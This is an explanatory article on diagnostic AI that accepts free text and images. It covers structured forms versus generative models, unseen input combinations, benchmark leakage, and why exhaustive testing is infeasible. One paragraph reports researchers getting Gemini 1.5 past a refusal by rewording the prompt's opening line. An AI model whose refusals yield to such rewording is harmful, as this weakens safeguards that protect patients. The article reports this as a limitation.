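# Free-text and multimodal inputs in clinical AI: the safety of diagnoses made from inputs never seen in development

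## What changes when a diagnostic program accepts free text and images instead of a form?

Diagnostic software takes information about a patient and returns possible diagnoses, or an estimate of how likely a given disease is. Doctors have had such programs since at least the 1980s. For most of that time, someone had to fill in predefined boxes with details such as the patient's age, sodium level, and a yes or no for fever. Such data, in named fields with fixed types and permitted values, are called structured input. Generative models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept free text, which is unrestricted writing such as a patient's message or a clinician's note. Many also accept multimodal input, which combines kinds of data, such as text with images, laboratory tables or sound.

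A program that accepts free text and images can produce a diagnosis from a combination of details that its developers never tried. This may help a patient with an unusual history, but nobody has checked how the program handles that combination, and a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a right one.

The program's output is usually a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. A doctor makes this list from the patient's account, the examination and the first test results, then asks questions or orders tests to narrow it. The ranking depends on danger as well as likelihood, so a rare condition that can kill within a day stays on the list until something rules it out.

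A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has had three days of fatigue. Her blood test shows a sodium of 121 mmol/L. The normal range is roughly 135 to 145, and a level this low can cause confusion and seizures. She has also sent a phone photo of a rash, with the message "started a new water tablet after my trip". "Water tablet" is an everyday British name for a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. Some diuretics are a common cause of low sodium, so the tablet probably belongs at the top of the list of possible causes. But she has also travelled, and some infections that travellers catch can cause a rash, fatigue and low sodium together. The rash could equally be a reaction to the tablet.

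### How a form becomes a fixed list of numbers

Suppose a developer has built a small diagnostic model with six fields: age, sex, sodium, fatigue, fever and rash. The model uses 1 for "female" and "yes" and 0 for "no", so it represents a 58-year-old woman with a sodium of 121, fatigue and a rash but no fever as (58, 1, 121, 1, 0, 1). It represents every other patient as six numbers in the same order.

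In one of the simplest designs, the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for each disease on its list. The weights come from the records of past patients. If $s_k$ is the total for disease $k$, the model converts the totals into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed diseases, so a disease missing from the list gets no probability, however well it fits. In *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, Armoundas and Singh (2026) distinguish non-generative models from generative ones on this basis. They describe a non-generative model as one that learns a mapping from inputs to targets and selects among predefined outcomes.

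Other structured models return a risk score. QRISK, a calculator from doctors and academics in the UK's National Health Service, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its third version, QRISK3, has fields for age, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a run of yes/no questions on matters such as migraine and steroid tablets. The underlying equation has the form

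$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\,e^{s}}$$

where $S_0$ is the share of people with reference values who get through the ten years without either event, and $s$ is again a weighted sum of the fields. With invented figures, if $S_0$ is 0.98 and the patient's fields triple the hazard, the risk is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%.

A form can also block a calculation. According to its manual page, Skyline's *QRISK3 Calculator* only accepts patients aged 25 to 84. Researchers fitted the equation using patients in that age range. Skyline also withholds the score until the clinician has entered five items, including the cholesterol ratio, which the public QRISK page lets users leave blank. Implementers therefore decide in advance even how a form handles a blank field.

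These checks are useful but limited. A sodium field that expects a number between, say, 90 and 200 will reject "lowish" and 1210, but it will accept 112 from someone who meant 121. Passing the checks shows only that each value is permitted, not that any patient had this combination of values in the development data (all the data used to train, tune or test the system before release).

Structured programs can take in far more information than a six-field form. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s, holds more than 6,100 clinical findings and more than 2,680 disease profiles, and returns a ranked differential. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, explain that the user enters a patient's details by searching a dictionary and picking terms from a controlled vocabulary. The program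 accepts laboratory results only as relative values such as "high" or "normal", so the user would enter the invented patient's sodium of 121 as "low", the same as a sodium of 105. The team also counted anything within 5% of the reference limits as normal. With a range of 135 to 145, that puts the lower cut-off at about 128, so they would have entered a sodium of 130 as normal.

A program can accept images without being generative. Many older models classify images, but each is designed for one kind of picture and chooses from one set of labels. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe that generation of models as built for a predefined input, endpoint and clinical context, with largely one model for each clinical objective. A chest X-ray classifier without an input check would assign chest X-ray labels to the photo of the rash.

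### How text and a photo become a written answer

A generative model composes its output instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Most current ones start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build specific products. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers first train the model on large volumes of unlabelled data, then fine-tune it on labelled examples such as conversations or annotated images.

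Google's MedGemma, a small open model that developers can adapt, is a convenient example because Google has published how it works. The large general models score much higher. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives accuracies on a set of medical exam questions of 69.1% for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 and 95.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The path that the patient's details take matters more here than these scores.

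The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. MedGemma's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelt drug name is split into several. Tokenizers of this kind can fall back on very small pieces, so they can process practically any string of characters. The program then converts each token into a list of numbers. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), which compares the two models on medical images, describes a version of MedGemma that uses 2,560 numbers per token.

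A separate component, an image encoder, processes the photo. Software first resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder then turns it into 256 image tokens, the equivalent of one for each 56-by-56-pixel square. A 12-megapixel phone photo starts with about fifteen times as many pixels as the resized version, so the open box loses information, as the form does, and fine texture in the rash may disappear before the language model receives anything.

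MedGemma 1.5 accepts up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI study, which come to 21,760 tokens. Google set that cap to keep memory use manageable during training, and the software samples longer scans at even intervals. There is no corresponding limit on what the slices may show or what text may accompany them.

Text tokens and image tokens then form one sequence, in whatever order the user supplied them. In *From large language models to multimodal AI*, Buess, Keicher and colleagues (2025) contrast this design with models that only match images to text, for retrieval or classification. In the combined design, images enter the language model directly, and its layers combine information from every part of the sequence. The tokens for "water tablet" can affect how the model processes "121", and both can affect how it processes the image of the rash.

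The answer comes out one token at a time. The review *Clinical insights* gives the probability of the next token as

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-1};\, c)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far and $c$ is the context, in this case the patient's details and any instructions. The model computes this probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same patient can get a different answer on a second run. If it always takes the likeliest token, as Google did when testing MedGemma on medical tasks, most of that variation goes away.

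This procedure explains why almost any input yields a fluent answer. The probabilities over the vocabulary add up to 1 whatever $c$ contains, so there is always a next token, and training has made the likely continuations read like good prose. No step in the calculation corresponds to "85 is too old". The probabilities also concern text, so a high probability for the name of a disease as the next word does not mean that the patient is likely to have that disease. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent outputs can omit critical alternatives, amplify false premises or convey unjustified certainty.

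Generative systems sometimes decline to answer because developers train them to or put filters around them, but such a refusal can be much less firm than a range check. When Feldman and colleagues gave 36 difficult cases to Gemini 1.5 in March 2024, it stopped halfway and returned a message that it was only a language model and could not respond. The researchers replaced the opening sentence of their instructions with "To the best of your ability as a language model", and it carried on, although the patient details were unchanged. Skyline's age limit would have excluded an 85-year-old however the request was worded. The Gemini example is a single anecdote, and the model is long out of date.

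### The FDA's example

In November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about devices that rely on generative models. The FDA's background paper for the meeting, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), contains an example very close to the invented patient. A chatbot could take free text or multimodal inputs covering laboratory data, vital signs, the patient's medical data and a description of the situation. It could then produce a differential diagnosis even if those details formed a "unique combination of inputs" that may never have come up during development.

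In this passage, part of a survey of possible applications, the FDA presented the ability to accept a greater variety of inputs as a capability of these products. A page earlier in the same discussion paper, the agency wrote that the ability to handle diverse and new tasks may also contribute to "uncertainty around the limits of a device's output". That uncertainty makes it harder to pin down the device's intended use, the maker's statement of what the device is for, on which its regulation depends. The agency was describing a possibility and gave no figures for how often such combinations occur or how well any model handles them.

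It is also hard to establish that a combination is new. The FDA noted that the training datasets for generative models are often so large that their developers cannot know everything in them. A different company usually sells the diagnostic product, and it may have trouble getting details of the training data from the foundation model's developer.

MedGemma's published lists of medical training data give some idea of the situation. The first version's training included 51,049 skin images from an internal collection. Version 1.5 added laboratory reports and synthetic health questions of the sort a user might type. These are mostly separate datasets. One dermatology set from Japan does come with visit records, but none of the descriptions mentions a rash photo together with a sodium result and a patient's message. MedGemma has therefore had training on each part of the invented patient, and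 quite possibly never on the whole. (The general-purpose data underneath are too broad for anyone to be sure.)

Whether a model can handle a new combination of familiar findings depends partly on how it processes them, and reviewers disagree about this. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues hold that foundation models can genuinely associate, reason and plan, beyond matching inputs to their training data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review from September 2026, treats language models as pattern-matching engines that approximate a differential diagnosis without understanding the underlying disease process. If the first view is right, models should often manage new combinations, whereas the second suggests they will have more difficulty as cases become less like the training data. Neither view predicts a model's answer for a particular patient, so the question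 needs experiments on altered and unfamiliar inputs.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, contrasts generative devices with software that has "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

### What the form drops and what the open box lets in

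The table follows the invented patient down both routes. The form is the six-field one from above.

| Detail | Six-field form | Multimodal generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 58 | Two numbers | The words as typed |
| Three days of fatigue | "Fatigue: yes", without the duration | The whole phrase |
| Sodium 121 mmol/L | The number 121 | The characters "121", or a picture of the report |
| Photo of the rash | "Rash: yes", if somebody ticks it | A shrunken image, as tokens |
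| New water tablet | Nothing | The phrase, without drug name or dose |
| The trip | Nothing | The phrase, without place or date |
| Fever, which she did not mention | The form asks | Nothing, unless somebody asks |

The form leaves out the best clue for this patient, her tablet, so the model has to explain her low sodium, fatigue and rash without it. A larger form may do only slightly better. QRISK has a field for blood pressure treatment, and she might well tick "yes", since doctors often prescribe diuretics for blood pressure. The tick would record neither which drug she takes nor that she has just started it. The developer of the six-field form could add "diuretic: yes/no" and "recent travel: yes/no" to cover her case, but the form would still miss the next patient's clue if it were a herbal tea or a marathon.

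The form prompts patients to report fever even if they wouldn't have thought to mention it, and anyone reading the form can see when a box is empty. A free-text message doesn't show which details are missing. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but the input format doesn't require it to.

Her message is also more ambiguous than the form, where each field has one intended meaning. A "water tablet" could be a tablet for purifying drinking water, which a traveller might well carry, and a "trip" could be a fall. Most readers would assume she meant a diuretic and a journey, and a good model probably would too, but "Have you travelled abroad in the past month?" is much less ambiguous. The program could also get her sodium level wrong if it has to read it from a picture of a laboratory report, a step that a correctly filled number field avoids. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter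 model scored between 64 and 91 out of 100 at extracting data from three internal sets of lab reports, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong items. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 81 and 93.

Free-text input also shifts the choice of which findings matter from a person to the model. Feldman and colleagues had three physicians review each case before anyone entered it into DXplain. In the subset of cases they analysed, all three physicians marked 91% of the clinical findings, but they agreed much less on which findings were relevant to the diagnosis. Of the findings that at least one physician considered relevant, only 20% were marked by all three, and half were marked by only one. The study required at least two physicians to mark a finding as relevant, so half of these findings were left out of the version restricted to relevant findings. The chatbots in the same study received the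 whole narrative, so no one had to select findings for them.

Accepting free text spares the clinician a difficult and rather arbitrary step, and it keeps details like the tablet. It also keeps whatever else the patient writes, such as that a neighbour has just had Lyme disease or that she is sure the shellfish was to blame. Those sentences go into the same sequence as the sodium result, and no field definition marks them as less important.

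Developers can also combine the two designs. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a language model extracts findings from a narrative and maps them to DXplain's vocabulary. The patient could then write freely while the diagnostic step ran on defined terms. That step could take her tablet into account only if the language model extracted it and the vocabulary had a term for it.

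## What counts as an input never seen in development, and when does it matter?

An unseen input differs from everything in the development data in its wording, content, combination of findings or types of data. The invented patient's message about her water tablet is almost certainly unseen, as is nearly every other message patients type. The term covers both harmless differences in wording and diseases absent from every model's training data, so the risks vary.

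### Four ways for an input to be new

New wording of a familiar case is usually the mildest kind of unseen input. The woman could have written "been on water pills since I got home, shattered for three days". The American "water pills" and the British "shattered", meaning exhausted, don't change her condition, so the list of likely causes should stay the same. In experiments with reworded cases, models have sometimes changed the list anyway, but a model that does this has misread a sentence and may have had all the medical knowledge it needed.

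Her original message is more likely to be a new combination of familiar findings. Low sodium, diuretics, rashes and travel are all common in medical writing, but it may include no case with all four in the order she gave them and with her numbers.

New content is a drug, disease or test that appeared after training. COVID-19 was new content for a model whose data ended in mid-2019. The model could recognise fever, cough and even loss of smell, but its data did not include the disease, and no reasoning about older text could reveal that sudden loss of smell would point to it in the spring of 2020. Developers can partly fix this by letting a model search current documents, provided that the search finds the right one. If the woman's tablet were a diuretic approved last month, a model without search might still infer from the drug's class that it can lower sodium, but it could not predict a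 rash that turned up unexpectedly in the drug's trials.

The remaining kind is a new combination of data types, such as a photo without a history. If a model learned about rashes from photos that always came with a written description, it may have relied on the description more than anyone realised, and would lack it when given only a photo. The woman's message combines a photo, a blood result and a sentence of history, which the model may have seen only separately in training.

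An input can be new in more than one of these ways. For example, a photo of a rash from a disease discovered last year, sent without any text, is new in both its content and its pattern of data types.

### Why a new combination is not dangerous in itself

Thirty yes/no findings can combine in more than a billion ways, so a program that could handle only the combinations in its development data would soon fail in a clinic. Doctors also face new combinations. No doctor has met this exact woman before, but most would have a sensible list of possible diagnoses within minutes, because they know about sodium, diuretics and travel separately and know something about how they relate.

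Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of elements correctly after learning them separately or in other combinations. Even the six-field form model has a crude version of it. It gives each finding the same weight whatever else is on the form, so it can produce an answer for a combination that none of its past patients had. This works as long as each finding contributes a fixed amount of evidence, but the evidence a finding provides often depends on the other findings.

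Suppose that 1% of patients have a certain disease. Each of two findings, A and B, is present in 50% of people with the disease and in 10% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of each finding, meaning how many times more common it is with the disease than without, is therefore 5. To update a probability, one converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so finding A gives

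$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5 = \frac{5}{99}$$

which is a probability of 5/104, or about 5%. If B is also present and each finding adds its full weight, the odds become 25/99 and the probability about 20%.

The second multiplication is correct only if the two findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. If B only repeats A, as "tired" repeats "fatigued", the probability stays at 5%. Counting people in a population of 10,000 makes the difference easier to see.

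| What is known | People with the disease | People without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| A is present | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| A and B are present, independent | 25 | 99 | 20% |
| A and B are present, B repeats A | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| A and B are present, and rarely coincide in people without the disease | 25 | 10 | 71% |

All three rows with both findings are consistent with the separate facts about A and B, so a model that learned each finding separately cannot determine which row applies. Those facts are compatible with any answer from 0% to 100%, because they put no useful limit on how often the findings occur together. A bigger model or a longer calculation using only those facts would not help. The model would need either data from patients who had both findings or some information about what causes the findings.

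A language model may well have the second of these. If a textbook in its training data explains that low sodium causes fatigue, the model has a basis for treating the two as partly the same evidence, even if no patient in that data had both. This is probably the best general reason to expect language models to handle new combinations better than a sum of weights does, though a model may not use such knowledge when needed.

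### The tablet, the trip, the rash and the sodium

For the invented patient, fatigue and low sodium are close to the "B repeats A" row. A sodium of 121 could easily make her tired, so once the result is known, her fatigue adds little evidence about whether the tablet is the cause. A program that gave both findings full weight would be overconfident, although the tablet might still be the most likely cause.

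The rash and the low sodium are harder to treat as separate evidence for an infection from her trip. Neither causes the other, but a diuretic can cause both, low sodium commonly and a rash occasionally. Among people who have just started a diuretic, the two findings will occur together more often than if they were independent. Her new tablet therefore makes the pair weaker evidence for an infection.

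The order of events also matters. Some diuretics make the skin react to sunlight, so a tablet and a sunny holiday can together explain a rash that neither would be likely to cause alone. But she started the tablet *after* her trip, which mostly rules this out unless she has been in strong sun since. A model could correctly learn that these drugs react with sun and that holidays involve sun, and still explain the rash wrongly because it missed the word "after".

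This patient's combination of findings could be new to the model but harmless if the tablet is the cause and any reasonable method would rank it first. It becomes dangerous when the right diagnosis depends on how the findings relate to each other and the model lacks or ignores that information. The severity of the error also matters, since ranking two mild rashes in the wrong order does less damage than leaving out a dangerous infection.

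### Familiar inputs can also go wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases developers used and the mix a system receives in practice. It concerns patients as a group, so it can cause errors even on an input that appears word for word in the training data.

In the population above with 1% prevalence, a person with finding A has about a 5% chance of disease. If the program is moved to a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the odds after the same finding are 1/9 × 5, or 5/9, which is a probability of 36%. A program that still returns 5% there is badly wrong, even about a patient just like those seen in development. A program moved in the other direction raises too many alarms.

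A shift can also change which diseases a finding is evidence for. Patients described sudden loss of smell in the same words in 2019 and in April 2020, but by April 2020 it was also evidence for COVID-19. Checking whether each input resembles the training data would miss that change, and would flag many harmless new combinations.

### How models combine pieces of evidence

The worked example suggests testing a model by showing it each finding alone, then both together, to see whether the second finding counts for more or less when the first is present. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liao, Deng and Ren ran this test on five small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. They used 900 cases from three datasets. For each of the 500 cases from DDXPlus, a set of simulated patients, they picked eight details and scored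 the possible diagnoses under all 256 combinations of showing and hiding them.

Their measure starts from $v$, the model's log-probability for one diagnosis minus that for its closest rival. For two details $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with both hidden. If "disease" and "no disease" were the only options and a model got the worked example exactly right, $v$ would be the logarithm of the odds. The interaction would then be 0 for independent findings, about −1.6 when B repeats A, and about +2.3 when the findings rarely coincide in people without the disease. A large interaction can therefore be a sign of good reasoning, and clinicians have to judge which ones make sense.

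In each of the five models, between 87% and 90% of the total interaction strength on DDXPlus came from two patterns that the team considered broadly plausible: evidence supporting the right diagnosis, and evidence for competing diagnoses counteracting each other. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions without knowing which model produced them, and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Because the team deliberately included many suspicious-looking interactions, the proportion judged invalid is not an estimate of how often these models go wrong.

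All 11 invalid interactions came from a group of 20 in which an absent finding had raised support for a diagnosis. In some, "no recent travel" counted in favour of allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. In others, fields about the skin supported an inguinal hernia or influenza. Testing the details one at a time would have found none of the 11, and testing them in pairs would have found only four, because the other seven involved three details together.

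These errors did not always affect the diagnosis. When the team removed the skin fields from the hernia case, the model's support for the hernia increased. In a larger follow-up, removing the suspicious travel statement caused a strong change in 11.6% of cases, compared with 5.6% of comparison cases where travel had mattered little. A family history of myasthenia gravis had a much bigger effect. Without it, BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, no longer ranked that disease first.

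The audit is good evidence that a model can name the right disease while combining the findings badly. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the five models chose from a list of options and got between 55% and 74% of the DDXPlus cases right. DDXPlus has also been public since 2022, so the models may have seen its cases during development. Liao and colleagues tested how models combine findings, which matters for new patients, but they did not compare new combinations with ones the models had already seen.

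In *On the Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai and colleagues (2024) gathered 106 datasets and classified each by type of image, part of the body and task. They withheld one combination of these elements, trained a model on other combinations that shared some of them, and tested it on the withheld one. Models did better on the withheld combination when training had covered its elements elsewhere, and worse when the researchers broke up those overlaps.

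This is encouraging for a model trained on many X-rays and many scans of feet but few X-rays of feet, and less so for the invented patient. The type of scan and the part of the body are nearly independent, so experience with both helps a lot in reading the image. Her rash and sodium may have one cause or two, and experience with each separately isn't enough to tell which.

### Changing the pattern of the answer

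Exam questions allow a different kind of test, in which the patient stays the same but the expected answer changes. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers" and kept 68 questions for which clinicians confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that reached the original diagnosis by reasoning should have rejected the remaining options once that diagnosis was removed.

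All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, about 9 percentage points, or 6 of the 68 questions. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 16 points, GPT-4o lost 37, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B lost 38, or 26 questions. The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were also the only ones built to work through a problem at length before answering.

The usual explanation is that the models had been matching familiar patterns of question and answer. This is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder. A test-taker can answer the original by picking whichever of the five diagnoses fits best, but has to judge every alternative bad enough to reject before choosing "none of the other answers". Models (and students) have probably also learned from past exams that this option is seldom right. Without doctors taking both versions, it is difficult to say how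 much of the drop in performance reflects poor reasoning.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two reasoning models did better than the others, which suggests that newer models would lose less. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), which tests health models in 15 languages, included a similar "none of the above" task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models tested. But it averaged the results with those of two other tasks, one with nonsensical questions and one with a confident wrong hint, so they cannot show whether this weakness has shrunk.

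### Success on unusual cases

The strongest evidence that models can manage strange combinations comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for mistakes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025.

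Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. MAI-DxO then had to ask questions and order tests, and a second language model released findings from the full case only on request. If the published case did not include a requested result, the second model invented a plausible one, because "not available" would have suggested that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. MAI-DxO therefore had to assemble the combination of findings itself, and the published write-up would not have shown it which question to ask next.

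The version published in *Science* in October 2026 used newer models. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on these cases. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the paper, puts accuracy at about 83% for MAI-DxO with GPT-5, 36% for doctors who could look things up and 22% for those who could not. Most of the ability was already in the model, since GPT-5 without the five roles reached 78.9%.

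One case is close to a pure example of a new combination. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with a past gastric bypass, which can reduce nutrient absorption, and with a diet low in fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it. The underlying model was the same, so GPT-5 evidently contained the knowledge needed to make the connection but didn't use it on its own. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the extra roles help with such cases.

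The journal's cases are also a very unusual mix. The 2025 version of the study included no patients who were healthy or had a trivial condition, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. A system tuned to this mix might overestimate the chance of scurvy in ordinary patients with sore gums, which is the prevalence problem from the worked example. The *Science* study partly addressed this by adding 325 emergency patients. DoNews reports about 80% accuracy on these patients, compared with 47% for doctors.

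### Did the models know the cases already?

A famous case can enter a model's training data before anyone tests the model on it, which researchers call leakage or contamination. The model may then recall the diagnosis, so a test meant to measure reasoning partly measures memory. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have been trained on them.

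To check whether the models were recalling cases from training, the researchers held back the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the training cutoffs of the models then under test. Accuracy on them was similar to accuracy on the 248 older cases, but it should have been lower if it had depended mainly on memorization.

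This check is sensible but has limited precision. With 56 cases and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error from chance is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the check could miss a modest benefit from memory. The newer cases might also have been a little easier, and "most" allows for exceptions.

The check is even weaker for the newer results. OpenAI lists GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its main training data end, as 30 September 2024. If the *Science* study kept the same 304 cases, as the matching number suggests, and the newest 56 appeared at a steady pace from January 2024 to May 2025, then fewer than 30 came after the cutoff. GPT-5 could therefore have read about most of the cases behind the 83%, so that figure does not measure performance on unseen patients. The earlier comparison of old and new cases still makes it unlikely that memory explains the whole result.

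The problem is worse for public exam questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for clinicians, scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026. These questions have been public for years, so a perfect score could reflect excellent medical knowledge, exposure to the answers in training, or both. Leakage also complicates the study by Bedi and colleagues, because a model that has memorized the original answer may do worse when that option is removed.

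Cases that researchers never released are more likely to be new to a model. Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* in April 2026 that compared doctors with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several experiments. According to allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, only one set of cases had been kept private specifically to prevent memorisation, and on that set the model did not differ significantly from doctors using conventional resources. The p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result does not show that the two were equal. The study also used records of real emergency patients. On these, the model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for doctors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Memorisation is unlikely to explain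 this advantage, because the records were probably never on the public internet.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether an input was in the training data. Even the developer may struggle to do so, given the size of the datasets the FDA described. Searching for an exact copy of a case is easy enough with access to the data, but it misses a translation, a lecture slide or a student's forum summary, any of which could reveal the diagnosis. A company building on someone else's model can usually search only the data it added itself.

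A training cutoff date helps show that a model hasn't seen an input, but doesn't guarantee it. Companies continue to train models on newer material after the main training stage, and a model with web search can find last week's case report while answering. Ghosh and colleagues used drug documents from the FDA's website to test models on material outside their training data, but a model could have trained on these public documents unless they appeared after its cutoff.

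We can be fairly confident that no model was trained on the invented patient's exact message. It is much harder to find out whether a model was trained on a case with the same tablet, the same rash and a similar sodium level. Such a case would help it determine whether her findings have one cause or two.

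## Why can't every input be tested before release, and what can testing show?

If developers could test every possible input, it wouldn't matter which ones a model had already seen. Even a modest form has too many. Thirty yes/no findings can combine in $2^{30}$ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Twenty laboratory results, each recorded as low, normal or high, multiply this by $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion:

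$$2^{30} \times 3^{20} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{18}$$

A computer running a million tests a second would need nearly 120,000 years to finish, and someone would also have to supply the correct answers. A doctor working nonstop, at one minute per combination, would need about 2,000 years to cover the thirty findings alone, without the laboratory results.

Many of these combinations describe no real patient, so the count overstates how much testing a form needs. But it omits most of the possible inputs to a program that accepts free text and images. The invented patient's message, "started a new water tablet after my trip", has eight words. Three acceptable choices for each word would give 6,561 messages with much the same meaning, and every change of light or angle gives a different photo of her rash.

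### How far a random sample goes

Testing a random sample of real cases can put an upper limit on the error rate without testing every possible input. The sample size needed does not depend on how many inputs are possible.

Suppose a program fails on a proportion $p$ of cases. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still allowed satisfies

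$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations on more than 30 patients with no complications.

| Clean tests in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
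|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A program that passes 1,000 tests may never fail, but the result is also compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, and the developer needs about 47,000 tests with no second failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

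Someone also has to mark the answers, and at five minutes each, 30,000 cases would take a doctor 2,500 hours. In *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*, a 2024 presentation, Garcia and Badano of the FDA list evaluation by another model, with human oversight, as a way to mark answers at scale. They list burdensome validation and leakage between models as drawbacks.

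If a marking model catches only 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to $3/(0.6n)$, or $5/n$, so 30,000 tests with no detected failures show only that the rate is below 1 in 6,000. Limbic, a company that makes an AI therapist, used a language model to score 19,674 real conversations, and clinicians independently scored 128 transcripts (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes*). A check of that size can show whether the model's scores broadly agree with the clinicians', but it would probably include few or no examples of a rare failure.

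### Where the limit stops applying

The rule of three applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the tests. Suppose a developer tests a program on 30,000 notes written by hospital doctors, finds no failures, and then offers it to patients typing at home. If 5% of the patients' messages are of a kind that never appears in doctors' notes, and the program fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 2.5%. That is 250 times the 0.01% limit from the tests, even though the developer calculated that limit correctly.

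The same problem can arise within one hospital. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of 1,000 clean tests involved patients with low sodium and a new medicine, the limit for those patients is about 6%, twenty times the limit for the whole sample.

Averages can also hide rare, severe errors. Suppose a program always misses a dangerous infection found in 1 of every 100,000 patients. A random sample of 30,000 has a 74% chance of containing no patient with the infection, so the program could easily pass every test. The developer can check for such errors by seeking out confirmed cases. If a program recognised the infection in 300 out of 300 cases, the limit on its miss rate would be 1%. Those cases need a separate result, because adding them to the random sample would distort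 the overall rate. A developer may also struggle to find 300 patients with such a rare disease.

An input that passes a test once may fail when it is run again, because outputs can vary between runs. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that this can happen even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make software always pick the most likely token. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured this variation in two small models that answer everyday questions about images. About 90% of the inputs that failed the first run failed again on the second, and between 0.3% and 0.6% of comparable inputs that passed the first run failed the second.

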